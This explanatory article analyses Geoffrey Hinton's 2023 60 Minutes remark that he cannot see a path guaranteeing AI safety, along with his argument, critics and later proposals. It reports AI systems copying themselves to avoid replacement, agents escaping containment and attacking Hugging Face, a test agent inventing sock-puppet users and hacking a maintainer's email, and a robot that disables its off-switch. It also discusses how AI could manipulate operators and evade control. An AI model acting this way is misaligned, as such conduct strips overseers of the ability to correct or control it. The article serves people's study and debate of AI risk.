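# Geoffrey Hinton on 60 Minutes: "I can't see a path that guarantees safety"

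## The interview and Hinton's exact words

"I can't see a path that guarantees safety" is a remark about artificial intelligence (AI) by Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind most current AI systems. He made it in an interview on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, which CBS broadcast on 8 October 2023. Scott Pelley, then a correspondent for the programme, asked him, "What is a path forward that ensures safety?" Hinton first said that he did not know, then made the remark (the safety line, for short). He went on to name the danger of takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's wishes. The wording here comes from the CBS News transcript of the segment, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023).

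### Who Hinton is

Hinton, who was born in London, took up neural networks in the 1970s, when few people expected software to imitate the brain. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that pass values to one another through connections. It learns its task through training, which strengthens some connections and weakens others, rather than from rules written by hand. As Spice (2019) recounts in *Hinton Shares 2019 Turing Award for Deep Learning*, Hinton co-wrote an influential paper in the 1980s on backpropagation, now the standard training algorithm for most such networks. Backpropagation sends information about an error back through the network's layers so that each connection can change to reduce the error. In the same years, he and Terrence Sejnowski invented the Boltzmann machine, one of the first networks to form its own internal representations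 of data. Later, at the University of Toronto, he and his students halved the error rates of programs that recognise objects in pictures.

He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for this work. The citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits the three with breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing."

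Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there and five months before the broadcast. He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google," as DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement gives no probability of extinction and proposes no way to prevent it. Hinton had therefore already publicly endorsed the view that AI might destroy humanity when Pelley asked him for a way to make it safe.

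Pelley introduced Hinton as "the Godfather of AI" and a winner of the Turing Award. On 8 October 2024, exactly a year after the broadcast, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) that he would share the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

### The exchange

Pelley did not specify what kind of safety he meant. In the broadcast, he lists several of Hinton's more immediate worries just before the question, from fake news to battlefield robots, so "safety" could cover all of them. Hinton's answer soon narrows to one danger.

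Hinton's answer begins, "I don't know. I-- I can't see a path that guarantees safety." The repeated "I" is a false start and doesn't affect the meaning. The safety line is the second of five sentences in the answer, and the last three give his reasons for it. "We're entering a period of great uncertainty," he said, because people are dealing with things they have never dealt with before. "The first time you deal with something totally novel, you get it wrong," he added, qualifying this with "normally." With AI, he said, "we can't afford to get it wrong."

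Pelley asked why people could not afford a mistake. "Well, because they might take over," Hinton replied. Pelley asked whether he meant take over from humanity. Hinton said yes and added, "That's a possibility."

The last question in the exchange was "Why would they want to?" Hinton did not answer it, at least in the broadcast. He said "I'm not saying it will happen," and added that it would be great to stop AI systems "ever wanting to" take over, but "it's not clear we can." He did not suggest a motive anywhere else in the segment either. His earlier answers concerned how a system might escape control, and the only mention of systems becoming "malevolent" came in a question from Pelley.

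Hinton is much more confident in some of these statements than in others. He says flatly that he can't see a path that guarantees safety. He calls takeover possible but says he is not predicting it, and he gives no percentage or date. He states only one claim as a general rule, that first attempts go wrong, and he qualifies it with "normally."

### Its place in the segment

CBS's *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023) lists the segment as 13 minutes long, and the exchange comes in the last four. Before it, Hinton makes several claims that his worry is based on.

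The segment opens with Pelley asking, "Does humanity know what it's doing?" Hinton says no, and adds that for the first time there may be "things more intelligent than us." He says that present systems understand and are intelligent, and that they probably lack much self-awareness but will acquire it in time. After some biography, Pelley turns to how the machines learn, using footage of football-playing robots from a project at Google's London laboratory in which Hinton had no part. The engineers had told the robots to score and left them to work out how. Hinton then says that the largest chatbots of the day had about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more than any person. This suggested to him that they had a better way of learning.

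Pelley objects that the technology was designed by people, so people must know how it works. "No, it wasn't," Hinton replies. He says people designed the learning algorithm, which he likens to designing the principle of evolution. The networks it produces are good at doing things, but their makers do not understand exactly how they do them.

The two passages on loss of control come next, a little before the middle of the segment. The timed captions in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, on the subtitling website Amara, place the first at 5:23. Pelley asks about systems that write and run their own computer code. Hinton calls this a serious worry because systems that modify themselves this way "might escape control." Half a minute later, Pelley raises the idea of switching off a malevolent system. Hinton replies that such systems will be able to manipulate people, having learned persuasion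 from every novel ever written and from "all the books by Machiavelli." He presumably means that they could talk their operators out of using the switch, though he does not say so.

The interview then covers more biography and a demonstration of Google's chatbot Bard, followed by a reasoning test Hinton had devised for GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. In the test, some rooms in his house are white, some blue and some yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. The answer also included a point Hinton had not thought of, that new white paint on the yellow rooms might not match once the yellow had faded. He tells Pelley that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us."

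The programme then turns to benefits and risks. Hinton picks health care as an area where AI is "almost entirely gonna do good." He says it already rivals radiologists at reading medical images and is designing drugs. Asked about risks, he begins with unemployment, describing a whole class of people who are out of work and "not valued much" because machines do what they used to do. Pelley, narrating, adds the risks of fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and autonomous battlefield robots. He then asks Hinton about a path that ensures safety.

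After the exchange, Pelley reports that Hinton has no regrets, because of AI's potential for good. (In May, on leaving Google, Hinton had said that part of him did regret his life's work.) Pelley then summarizes what Hinton thinks people should do now: researchers should run experiments to understand AI, governments should regulate it, and a world treaty should ban military robots. Pelley does not specify which experiments or regulations, and Hinton could not guarantee that these steps would be enough.

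Pelley's narration is also the source of the comparison with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb and later campaigned against the hydrogen bomb. Pelley says, "He reminded us of Robert Oppenheimer," which could mean that Hinton mentioned Oppenheimer or that Pelley saw a likeness. The parallel was already in use. The Center for AI Safety had quoted Oppenheimer when it released the Statement on AI Risk in May.

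Near the end of the interview, Hinton says that people may look back on this time as "a kind of turning point," when humanity had to decide whether to develop these systems further and how to protect itself if it did. "I think my main message is there's enormous uncertainty," he says, and the interview ends with him saying "we just don't know." The University of Toronto, Hinton's own university, ran a short notice about the interview, *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*, which quotes his main message but leaves out "I can't see a path that guarantees safety."

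### Versions of the text

CBS has shown the segment more than once, and the transcript now on its website differs slightly from the first broadcast. A note at the top describes it as "an updated version" of the October 2023 story. In it, Pelley gives Hinton's age as 76, which Hinton reached in December 2023, and refers to the first showing as "last year." The transcript is probably from the repeat of 16 June 2024, which has a separate page, CBS News' second posting of *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly*. The network later released the interview again under the label "60 Minutes Archive," as CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton*.

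Hinton's words seem to be the same in both broadcasts, with updates only to Pelley's narration, where ages and dates were out of date. Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton*, a machine-made transcript, must derive from the 2023 version, because in it Pelley says that Hinton is 75 and that viewers first saw the London laboratory "this past April." From Pelley's question about safety to Hinton's last "wanting to," it matches the later CBS text word for word, apart from the false start. The software probably removed the false start, since Coconote also lacks a second stumble that CBS prints in the answer about unemployment ("what they-- what they used to do"). The transcript has other errors, such as "benevolent" for "malevolent," so it would be weak evidence alone. But Fortune (2023) reported the same key words two days after the broadcast, writing that Hinton "couldn't see a path that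 guarantees safety." It is correct to quote the safety line without the stammer.

A transcript of the broadcast does not contain the full conversation. *60 Minutes* edits its interviews, so a viewer cannot assume that the answers are complete or in their original order. In October 2024, Donald Trump accused the programme of deceitfully editing an interview with Kamala Harris. In CBS News' *A statement from 60 Minutes*, the programme denied the charge and explained that it had aired a shorter portion of an answer than another CBS programme had used. That dispute did not involve Hinton, and there is no sign that CBS distorted what he said.

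The exchange was probably continuous. Pelley's follow-up questions repeat Hinton's phrases ("Can't afford to get it wrong, why?" and "Take over from humanity?"), most likely because he had just heard them. It is less clear whether the remarks shown before and after the exchange were also next to it in the interview, since narration covers both transitions. Hinton may have talked about unemployment long before or long after he talked about safety, and the "main message" that closes the segment may not have been the last thing he said to Pelley.

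CBS certainly had more material than it broadcast. CBS News' companion article, *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, arranges Hinton's remarks in a different order, starting with the turning point and finishing with the argument about novel things. It paraphrases the safety line, which the transcript quotes in his words. It also includes a remark found in neither version of the segment, that people should feel "quite a lot of awe" at AI and "a little tiny bit of dread, because it's best to be careful." This is noticeably milder than "we can't afford to get it wrong," but the article does not give the question he was answering, so it is hard to know how much of the subject he meant the remark about dread to cover.

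## What the sentence claims and the argument behind it

When Hinton says "I can't see a path that guarantees safety," he claims only that he knows of no such path, not that none exists today or that none could ever exist. He starts with "I don't know" and continues in the first person, which limits the claim to his own knowledge.

Hinton's word is enough to establish that he can't see a path that guarantees safety. To show that no such path exists today, he would have to go through other people's work on AI safety and explain why all of it falls short, which he did not attempt in the interview. That he can't see one is still some evidence, because he would probably have heard of a method that worked. CBS made the stronger claim on his behalf when it captioned a clip of the interview "There's no guaranteed path to safety."

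To show that no guarantee is possible, Hinton would have to rule out future methods as well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has come closer to doing so. In 2019 he debated AI risk in public with Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others, and the exchange is online as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Bengio summarized Russell as worrying that the problem of giving machines the right values "may be intractable" because some gap will always remain for a powerful system to exploit.

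A month after the broadcast, Hinton went further and described what anyone currently knows, not only what he himself could see. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), a New Yorker profile, quotes him on how to prevent AI systems from ever wanting control: "nobody knows the answer." But he also called it "the research question," which suggests he thinks it may have an answer.

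### A missing guarantee and a high risk

A guarantee of safety is an assurance that a harmful outcome will not happen, so anyone who puts the chance of that outcome above zero can sincerely say Hinton's sentence. That includes people who put the risk of an AI takeover at 0.1%, 15% or 90%. They would probably disagree about what to do next, since someone at 0.1% might go on building AI with ordinary precautions and someone at 90% would surely want to stop. We can't tell from the sentence how high Hinton thinks the risk is, though he has given estimates elsewhere.

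Bengio made a similar point in the 2019 debate. He suggested that LeCun and his ally Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability that people can solve the problem of machine values, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. If so, part of their dispute is about how small a risk must be to be acceptable.

A small risk can also add up. Suppose there are 50 AI systems and each independently has a 1% chance of failing catastrophically. The chance that none of them fails is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39%. To bring that down to 1%, the builders would have to cut each system's risk to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a probability for a real system.

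Multiplying 0.99 by itself 50 times is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. If the 50 systems were identical copies in identical conditions, they would all fail or none would, and the chance of a catastrophe would stay at 1%. If no two could fail together, the chance would be 50%. Real systems probably share many flaws, because developers use similar methods and data. Shared flaws lower the chance of at least one failure, but they also mean that when one system fails, many others are likely to fail too.

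### The argument in five premises

Hinton gave his reasons to Pelley in scattered remarks and never set them out as an argument. Put in order, they come to this:

1. AI may become more intelligent than people.
2. Dealing with something more intelligent than people is wholly new.
3. People normally get wholly new things wrong at first.
4. Getting AI wrong could mean takeover, which might be irreversible.
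5. It is not clear that people can stop AI from wanting control.

He did not use the word "irreversible." It is the most natural explanation of why "we can't afford to get it wrong."

Premises 4 and 5 alone are enough to support Hinton's statement that he can't see a path that guarantees safety. If AI could take over, and nobody is sure how to stop it from wanting to, then nobody can guarantee safety. Premises 1 to 3 are reasons to think the danger is serious and not just conceivable. Refuting one of them would lower the estimated risk, perhaps by a lot, but would not guarantee safety.

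### Whether AI will become more intelligent than people

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued with Hinton about machine intelligence for thirty years, published the interview transcript in October 2023 with his own comments inserted, as though he had been on a panel with Hinton and the interviewer. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, then added his own comments to Marcus's version in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, mostly taking Hinton's side.

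Marcus denied that the chatbots of 2023 were intelligent or understood what they produced, and he doubted that machines more intelligent than people were close. His main evidence was that the chatbots were unreliable. One had produced a false report that Liz Cheney had replaced Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the House by a vote of 220 to 215. A chatbot could learn that Tom Cruise was the son of Mary Pfeiffer and fail to infer that she was his mother. Marcus also rejected Hinton's claim that a program must understand sentences to predict the next word well. He argued that a program with a large enough database could do a half-decent job by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came after it. He complained that *60 Minutes* had shown GPT-4 passing Hinton's house-painting test but none of the tests that such systems failed.

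Downes replied that people make silly mistakes too. He argued that understanding can't just mean getting facts right and reasoning correctly, because early rule-based programs did both and nobody credited them with understanding. He added that networks like GPT-4 do not work by looking up sentences, which Marcus had partly conceded. Downes's argument is stronger than Marcus's on lookup but weaker on evidence, since one successful riddle shows very little about how reliably a system reasons.

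However, Premise 1 is about what AI may become, and a list of errors from 2023 is weak evidence about that. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped discover a new enzyme system with properties similar to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. Claude could not have copied an unknown enzyme system from existing text. Hinton told Pelley that AI would be very good at designing drugs, and Marcus commented, "Another promise, no proof yet." The enzyme discovery is the kind of contribution to new biology Marcus was asking to see, although an enzyme system is not a drug and "helped" leaves Claude's share of the work unclear.

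LeCun remains unimpressed by language models, which "fool us into thinking they are smart," he told an audience in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But he was arguing for a different route to human-like intelligence, so he does not dispute that machines could reach it.

The argument may not need premise 1 in full, because an unreliable system with enough power could be dangerous without being more intelligent than anyone. Marcus agreed with Hinton that AI systems will be able to manipulate people, and said they need not understand Machiavelli "if they parrot the right bits of text." He also thought that systems might escape control because they don't know what they are doing.

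### Novelty and first mistakes

LeCun disputed the novelty in the 2019 debate. He argued that people have been setting goals for "super-human" entities for millennia by using laws to control corporations and governments, though he admitted that this sometimes fails. The comparison is useful, but a corporation consists of people, who can refuse orders, go to prison or die. Hinton told Rothman that digital intelligence differs on this point. Ten thousand copies of a network can each learn something different and share it all, and if every computer running the network were destroyed, someone who had stored its connection strengths could run it again on a new one. No company or government has ever been able to do this, so premise 2 holds up fairly well.

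Premise 3 is true of many technologies, and engineers usually make such technologies safe by studying early failures and correcting them. LeCun's examples were jetliners that lost their wings, cars without seat belts and roads without speed limits. He expected mistakes with AI too, but did not think there was a high risk of accidentally building a threat to humanity's existence.

This way of making things safe requires people to survive the failures. After an early jetliner crashed, investigators could examine the wreck and others could build a better aircraft, but after a takeover there might be nobody able to correct anything. Much therefore depends on whether small failures come first and engineers learn enough from them to prevent the large one. Downes distinguished small failures from large ones in his reply to Hinton's "we can't afford to get it wrong," writing that it doesn't matter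 much if ChatGPT gets the Speaker's name wrong, but it does matter if it starts a nuclear war.

Small failures have come first so far. In July 2026, according to Ma, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then added safeguards, and in September it disclosed further hacks, some of which happened after the safeguards were in place. Both sides can use this case, because the company found the failures and kept working to correct them, as LeCun would expect, but its first correction was not enough.

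### Whether a takeover could be undone

Hinton is much more pessimistic about winning a struggle with AI than about avoiding one. "I don't think there's any chance of us maintaining control if they want control," he said in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*. The "if" leaves open the possibility of building systems that never want control, which is why premise 5 is so important to his argument.

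LeCun thinks people would win. In the 2019 debate he argued that even a superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would be vulnerable to physical attack. A virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He also proposed building a second machine solely to neutralize the first. He said the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

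This is more confident than the evidence allows. A physical attack would have to reach every stored copy of the system. The defending machine would need as much computing power as its opponent, which nobody can promise, and Bengio pointed out that it might also have both the wrong values and weapons. But Hinton also went beyond the evidence when he called such a struggle "hopeless" in the same interview. Premise 4 requires only that a lasting takeover could happen, and even Marcus, who thinks other dangers are more pressing, wrote that "we can't fully rule it out."

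### Why a machine would want control

Pelley's question of why AI systems would want to take over went unanswered. LeCun thinks they would have no reason to. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American, he and Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts, but AI systems did not evolve, so they need not have a drive for self-preservation, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador noted that orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live largely solitary lives and the females do not seek dominance.

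Hinton replies that a system could come to seek control without any instinct for it, because somebody gave it an ordinary task. He told Rothman that an effective system must be able to create its own subgoals, which it pursues because they help with another goal. One subgoal, "get more control," helps with almost every goal. Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 he was naming two such subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

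Russell had put the same idea mathematically in the 2019 debate. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human who might switch it off, and a button that disables the human. The coffee is worth 1 point, and there is a probability *p* that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button first. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

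LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. He is right in the coffee example. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for pressing the button, the robot can expect only 1 − *c* by pressing it, so it will leave the human alone as long as *c* is greater than *p*. But this robot has only one harmful option, and its designers know what it is. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that in real life there are too many exceptions to list, and that companies have strong incentives to sell a system before they have finished.

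In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes a different step. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, this does not show that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Defenders of the argument have to show that AI systems would lack such restraint. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused. This is some evidence that a language model can recognize what people really want from it, but its answer about an imaginary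 case may be a poor guide to how it acts when it has a task to finish.

Hinton has accepted part of this. Ma reports that in September 2026 Hinton imagined an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that nobody had meant that. He still worried that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they are given, not with human well-being.

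Evidence from actual systems is harder to interpret than Hinton sometimes suggests. In a lecture in July 2025 he described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server, and concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traced the story to a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also supplied an email explaining how it might copy itself. (Hinton told the magazine that his source was a paragraph in an Anthropic document.) The test therefore provides little evidence of how a chatbot behaves under ordinary instructions. It does fit the subgoal argument, though, because the chatbot copied itself as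 a means to the energy goal the researchers had given it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the whole argument rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence, since a person who goes to get coffee does not accumulate all the world's resources along the way. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, thinks that a system can care about survival only if it has something like a living body that it must constantly maintain. He may be right, but a system that resists being switched off is a problem for its operators whether or not it cares about survival.

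These objections seriously weaken any claim that AI systems will probably seek control. They weaken premise 5 less, because it is only the claim that it is unclear whether people can stop AI systems from wanting control. To refute that, LeCun would have to show that his safeguards work on systems far more capable than today's.

### Misuse, and whether anything is guaranteed

Marcus wrote in his annotations that he was much more worried about people deliberately misusing AI than about machines deliberately taking over, and Downes agreed. This is a disagreement about priorities, and the risk of misuse makes safety harder to guarantee, because some users would want to do harm even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. Bengio asked in 2019 how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. Hinton shares the concern and has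 named Vladimir Putin as someone who might give an AI system a murderous goal. Marcus also does not want people to choose between the two dangers. He argues in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that present systems already pose enormous risks and that future ones might be even harder to control.

Marcus accepted Hinton's statement about safety itself. He wrote that people could do a lot to help, but nothing he could see would "absolutely guarantee safety." Downes responded, "Nothing is risk free." He argued that standing still has risks too, and that people should ask what the risks are and who has to bear them.

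He is right that no technology comes with a guarantee. The sentence about safety would also be true of cars, vaccines and kitchen knives, so on its own it is no reason to treat AI differently. But people accept cars without a guarantee partly because they know roughly how often cars kill, and because no crash can kill everyone. Nobody knows how likely an AI takeover is, and one could kill everyone. Hinton's case for special caution therefore rests on his claim that people can't risk a mistake, which is the only reason the missing guarantee matters.

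Hinton also didn't treat the lack of a guarantee as a sufficient reason to stop. Earlier in 2023, he had declined to sign a petition to pause AI research for at least six months. "China's not going to stop developing it for six months," he told Rothman.

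## Hinton's later answers and other proposed routes to safety

Hinton had faced much the same question five months before the broadcast. In early May 2023 he told a conference audience, "I wish I had a nice simple solution for this, but I don't," and added, "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) quotes a slightly more hopeful version of the same remark, in which Hinton says people should think hard together "and see whether there is a solution."

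Hinton called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic," and on 5 May he tweeted that development should continue with "comparable resources" going into making AI safe. The proposal did not specify what the safety researchers would do. With climate change, he said, people at least know the remedy, which is to stop burning carbon.

### Experiments on weaker systems

By June 2024 Hinton was more specific, suggesting in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* that companies spend 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources studying how AI might evade human control. He wanted "lots of empirical experiments when it's slightly less smart than us," so that people would "still have a chance at staying in control." He doubted any company would do this alone, because its rivals would keep going, and he thought only governments were powerful enough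 to slow them down. Companies might not object to a rule that applied to all of them. He also expected rival countries to cooperate, since none of them wants a superintelligence to take over.

"A chance" is well short of a guarantee. The experiments would show how the weaker system behaves, but its successor might behave differently, for example because it can tell when someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale."

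### From a tiger cub to a mother

In 2025 Hinton compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says the owner should worry unless "very sure that it's not gonna want to kill you" once it grows up. He now wanted AI companies to devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. CBS asked the companies how much they used for it, and none gave a number.

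Later that year, Hinton proposed a way to shape what a superintelligent AI wants. Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, reports that he had come to think the safest course was to build superintelligent systems that care about people as a mother cares about her infant: "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother." He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The baby has this control because mothers evolved to find its crying unbearable and to have hormones that reward nurturing.

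The proposal addresses the weakest point in his argument to Pelley, that it isn't clear people can stop AI from wanting control. Hinton thinks people would lose a struggle with a superintelligence, so he wants to make the struggle unnecessary. He argues that a caring system would keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because they know the child would suffer. If one "AI mother" did go wrong, others would have to restrain it, which is close to LeCun's idea of building a second machine to neutralize the first.

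The point about rewriting code is a good one, but a system whose care is slightly wrong would have the same reason to protect its values from people trying to correct them. Developers would therefore have to get the care right before the system became too powerful to correct, and Hinton had told Pelley that people normally get novel things wrong the first time. Nobody yet knows how to build maternal care into a machine. The standard way to shape a chatbot's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Hinton says that producing answers people like is different from having the goals people intended.

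Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected for another reason. She told CNN in August 2025 that Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Hinton has since conceded much of the factual basis for her objection. Ma quotes him saying in September 2026 that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done." The maternal proposal could therefore succeed and still leave people without control of their own affairs. Whether that would count as a takeover depends on whether people had agreed to it.

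In October 2025, Hinton also signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The letter called for a ban on pursuing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. This looks like a change of mind, since he had earlier declined to sign a petition for a six-month pause. However, a ban would work only as long as everybody obeyed it, and a year later he was again saying that AI development will not stop.

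### Approval before release

On 16 September 2026 Hinton spoke at a private briefing for US senators. The other speakers included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). According to Ma, Hinton told journalists afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. He said one argument that had resonated with the senators was a comparison with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before a company can sell them.

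He explained the idea further in a 6 October interview with the podcaster Nayeema Raza, which Huxiu's *"AI教父"辛顿最新警告* (2026) summarizes in Chinese. A developer would have to collect evidence that its system was safe, and independent evaluators would have to check that evidence before the system could go on sale. Companies now tend to release a model first and fix it when something goes wrong. Hinton praised a plan by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the leading companies to slow down, but he told the Atlantic that slowing down was not enough without independent evaluators. He likes to say that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

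Approving medicines has never guaranteed their safety. The FDA approves a drug when its benefits seem to outweigh its risks, and it is sometimes wrong. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The agency can at least rely on clinical trials, which compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. AI has no equivalent test for loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine or seize human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests. An approval agency would have to develop the science while already making decisions, and Hinton thinks there may be only a year or two to prepare.

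### Containment

Hinton told Raza that a model stored as a file does nothing, and that the danger starts when a company runs it to test it. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for this danger. Ma describes the recent escapes at OpenAI as breakouts from supposedly secure training environments. Approval before sale would not necessarily cover that stage either.

The open letter that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed on 13 October 2026, with about 400 other scientists, deals with this earlier stage. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter calls for a global organisation to write containment rules for models with hacking abilities and log the times those rules fail. The signatories want such models cut off from the internet by default, according to *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026), and want breaches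 made public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Public records would be useful even if containment often failed, because companies could learn from failures that others might otherwise keep quiet.

Containment also depends on the people who operate it, and Hinton had warned Pelley that AI will be able to manipulate people. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, described a recent case of such manipulation. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers stood in its way, it invented another user to argue that the request was reasonable. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the agent also hacked a maintainer's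 email. Cutting a model off from the internet would prevent this trick, but somebody would still have to read the model's output and decide what to do with it.

Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks that Hinton hosts in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano said on the first night that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." Hinton gave no number or date in his own warning there. He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that people do not know how to make sure it stays under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. Three years after the broadcast, Hinton had made several proposals but was still giving the answer he gave Pelley.

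### More optimistic and still alarmed

Yet Hinton has also said that he is "more optimistic than I was a year or two ago," when he "couldn't see any possibilities." CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety* takes the remarks from an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz and gives Hinton's two reasons. People might be able to design AI systems that care about them. They might also be able to use Bengio's idea of building systems that only make predictions and can't act.

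Bengio and colleagues had set out this idea in February 2025 under the name Scientist AI. Such a system would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could also guard other systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm, and blocking the action if the probability is above a limit. Even with a very low limit, an estimate can be wrong, and people could still use accurate predictions to cause harm. Companies also have a strong incentive to sell systems that act.

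Hinton has gone from seeing no possibilities to seeing two, but he says only that each "might be possible," so he can still truthfully say that he can't see a path that guarantees safety. His optimism and his worry can grow in the same year because they concern different questions. He is hopeful that a safe design exists, but his warnings are mostly about whether anyone will find it and use it in time, while companies compete for profit and AI improves faster than he expected.

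Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a risk estimate alone doesn't show why someone thinks a catastrophe is likely. One person may give a high probability because they think the world can't prevent it, and another because they think the world could but won't. Hinton's estimates are harder still to interpret because they cover different outcomes and periods.

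| Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 50-50 | AI becomes more intelligent than people | Next 20 years | BNN Bloomberg |
| 2024 | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | None given | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | "Eventually" | CBS News |
| Cited in October 2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | Constantin |

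The 50-50 figure is for AI becoming more intelligent than people, which is different from catastrophe because such an AI might be harmless. The two estimates of 10–20% are also for different events, one for takeover and the other for extinction, since people could survive a takeover. If Hinton means both literally, he must think nearly every takeover would end in extinction. More likely, he uses the range loosely for the whole danger.

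His estimate of more than 50% is harder to reconcile with the others. Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has listed it as his independent impression, and 10–20%, the range he usually gives in public, as his estimate after considering other people's opinions. The distinction is sensible because an expert who knows that equally informed colleagues disagree has a reason to move towards their views.

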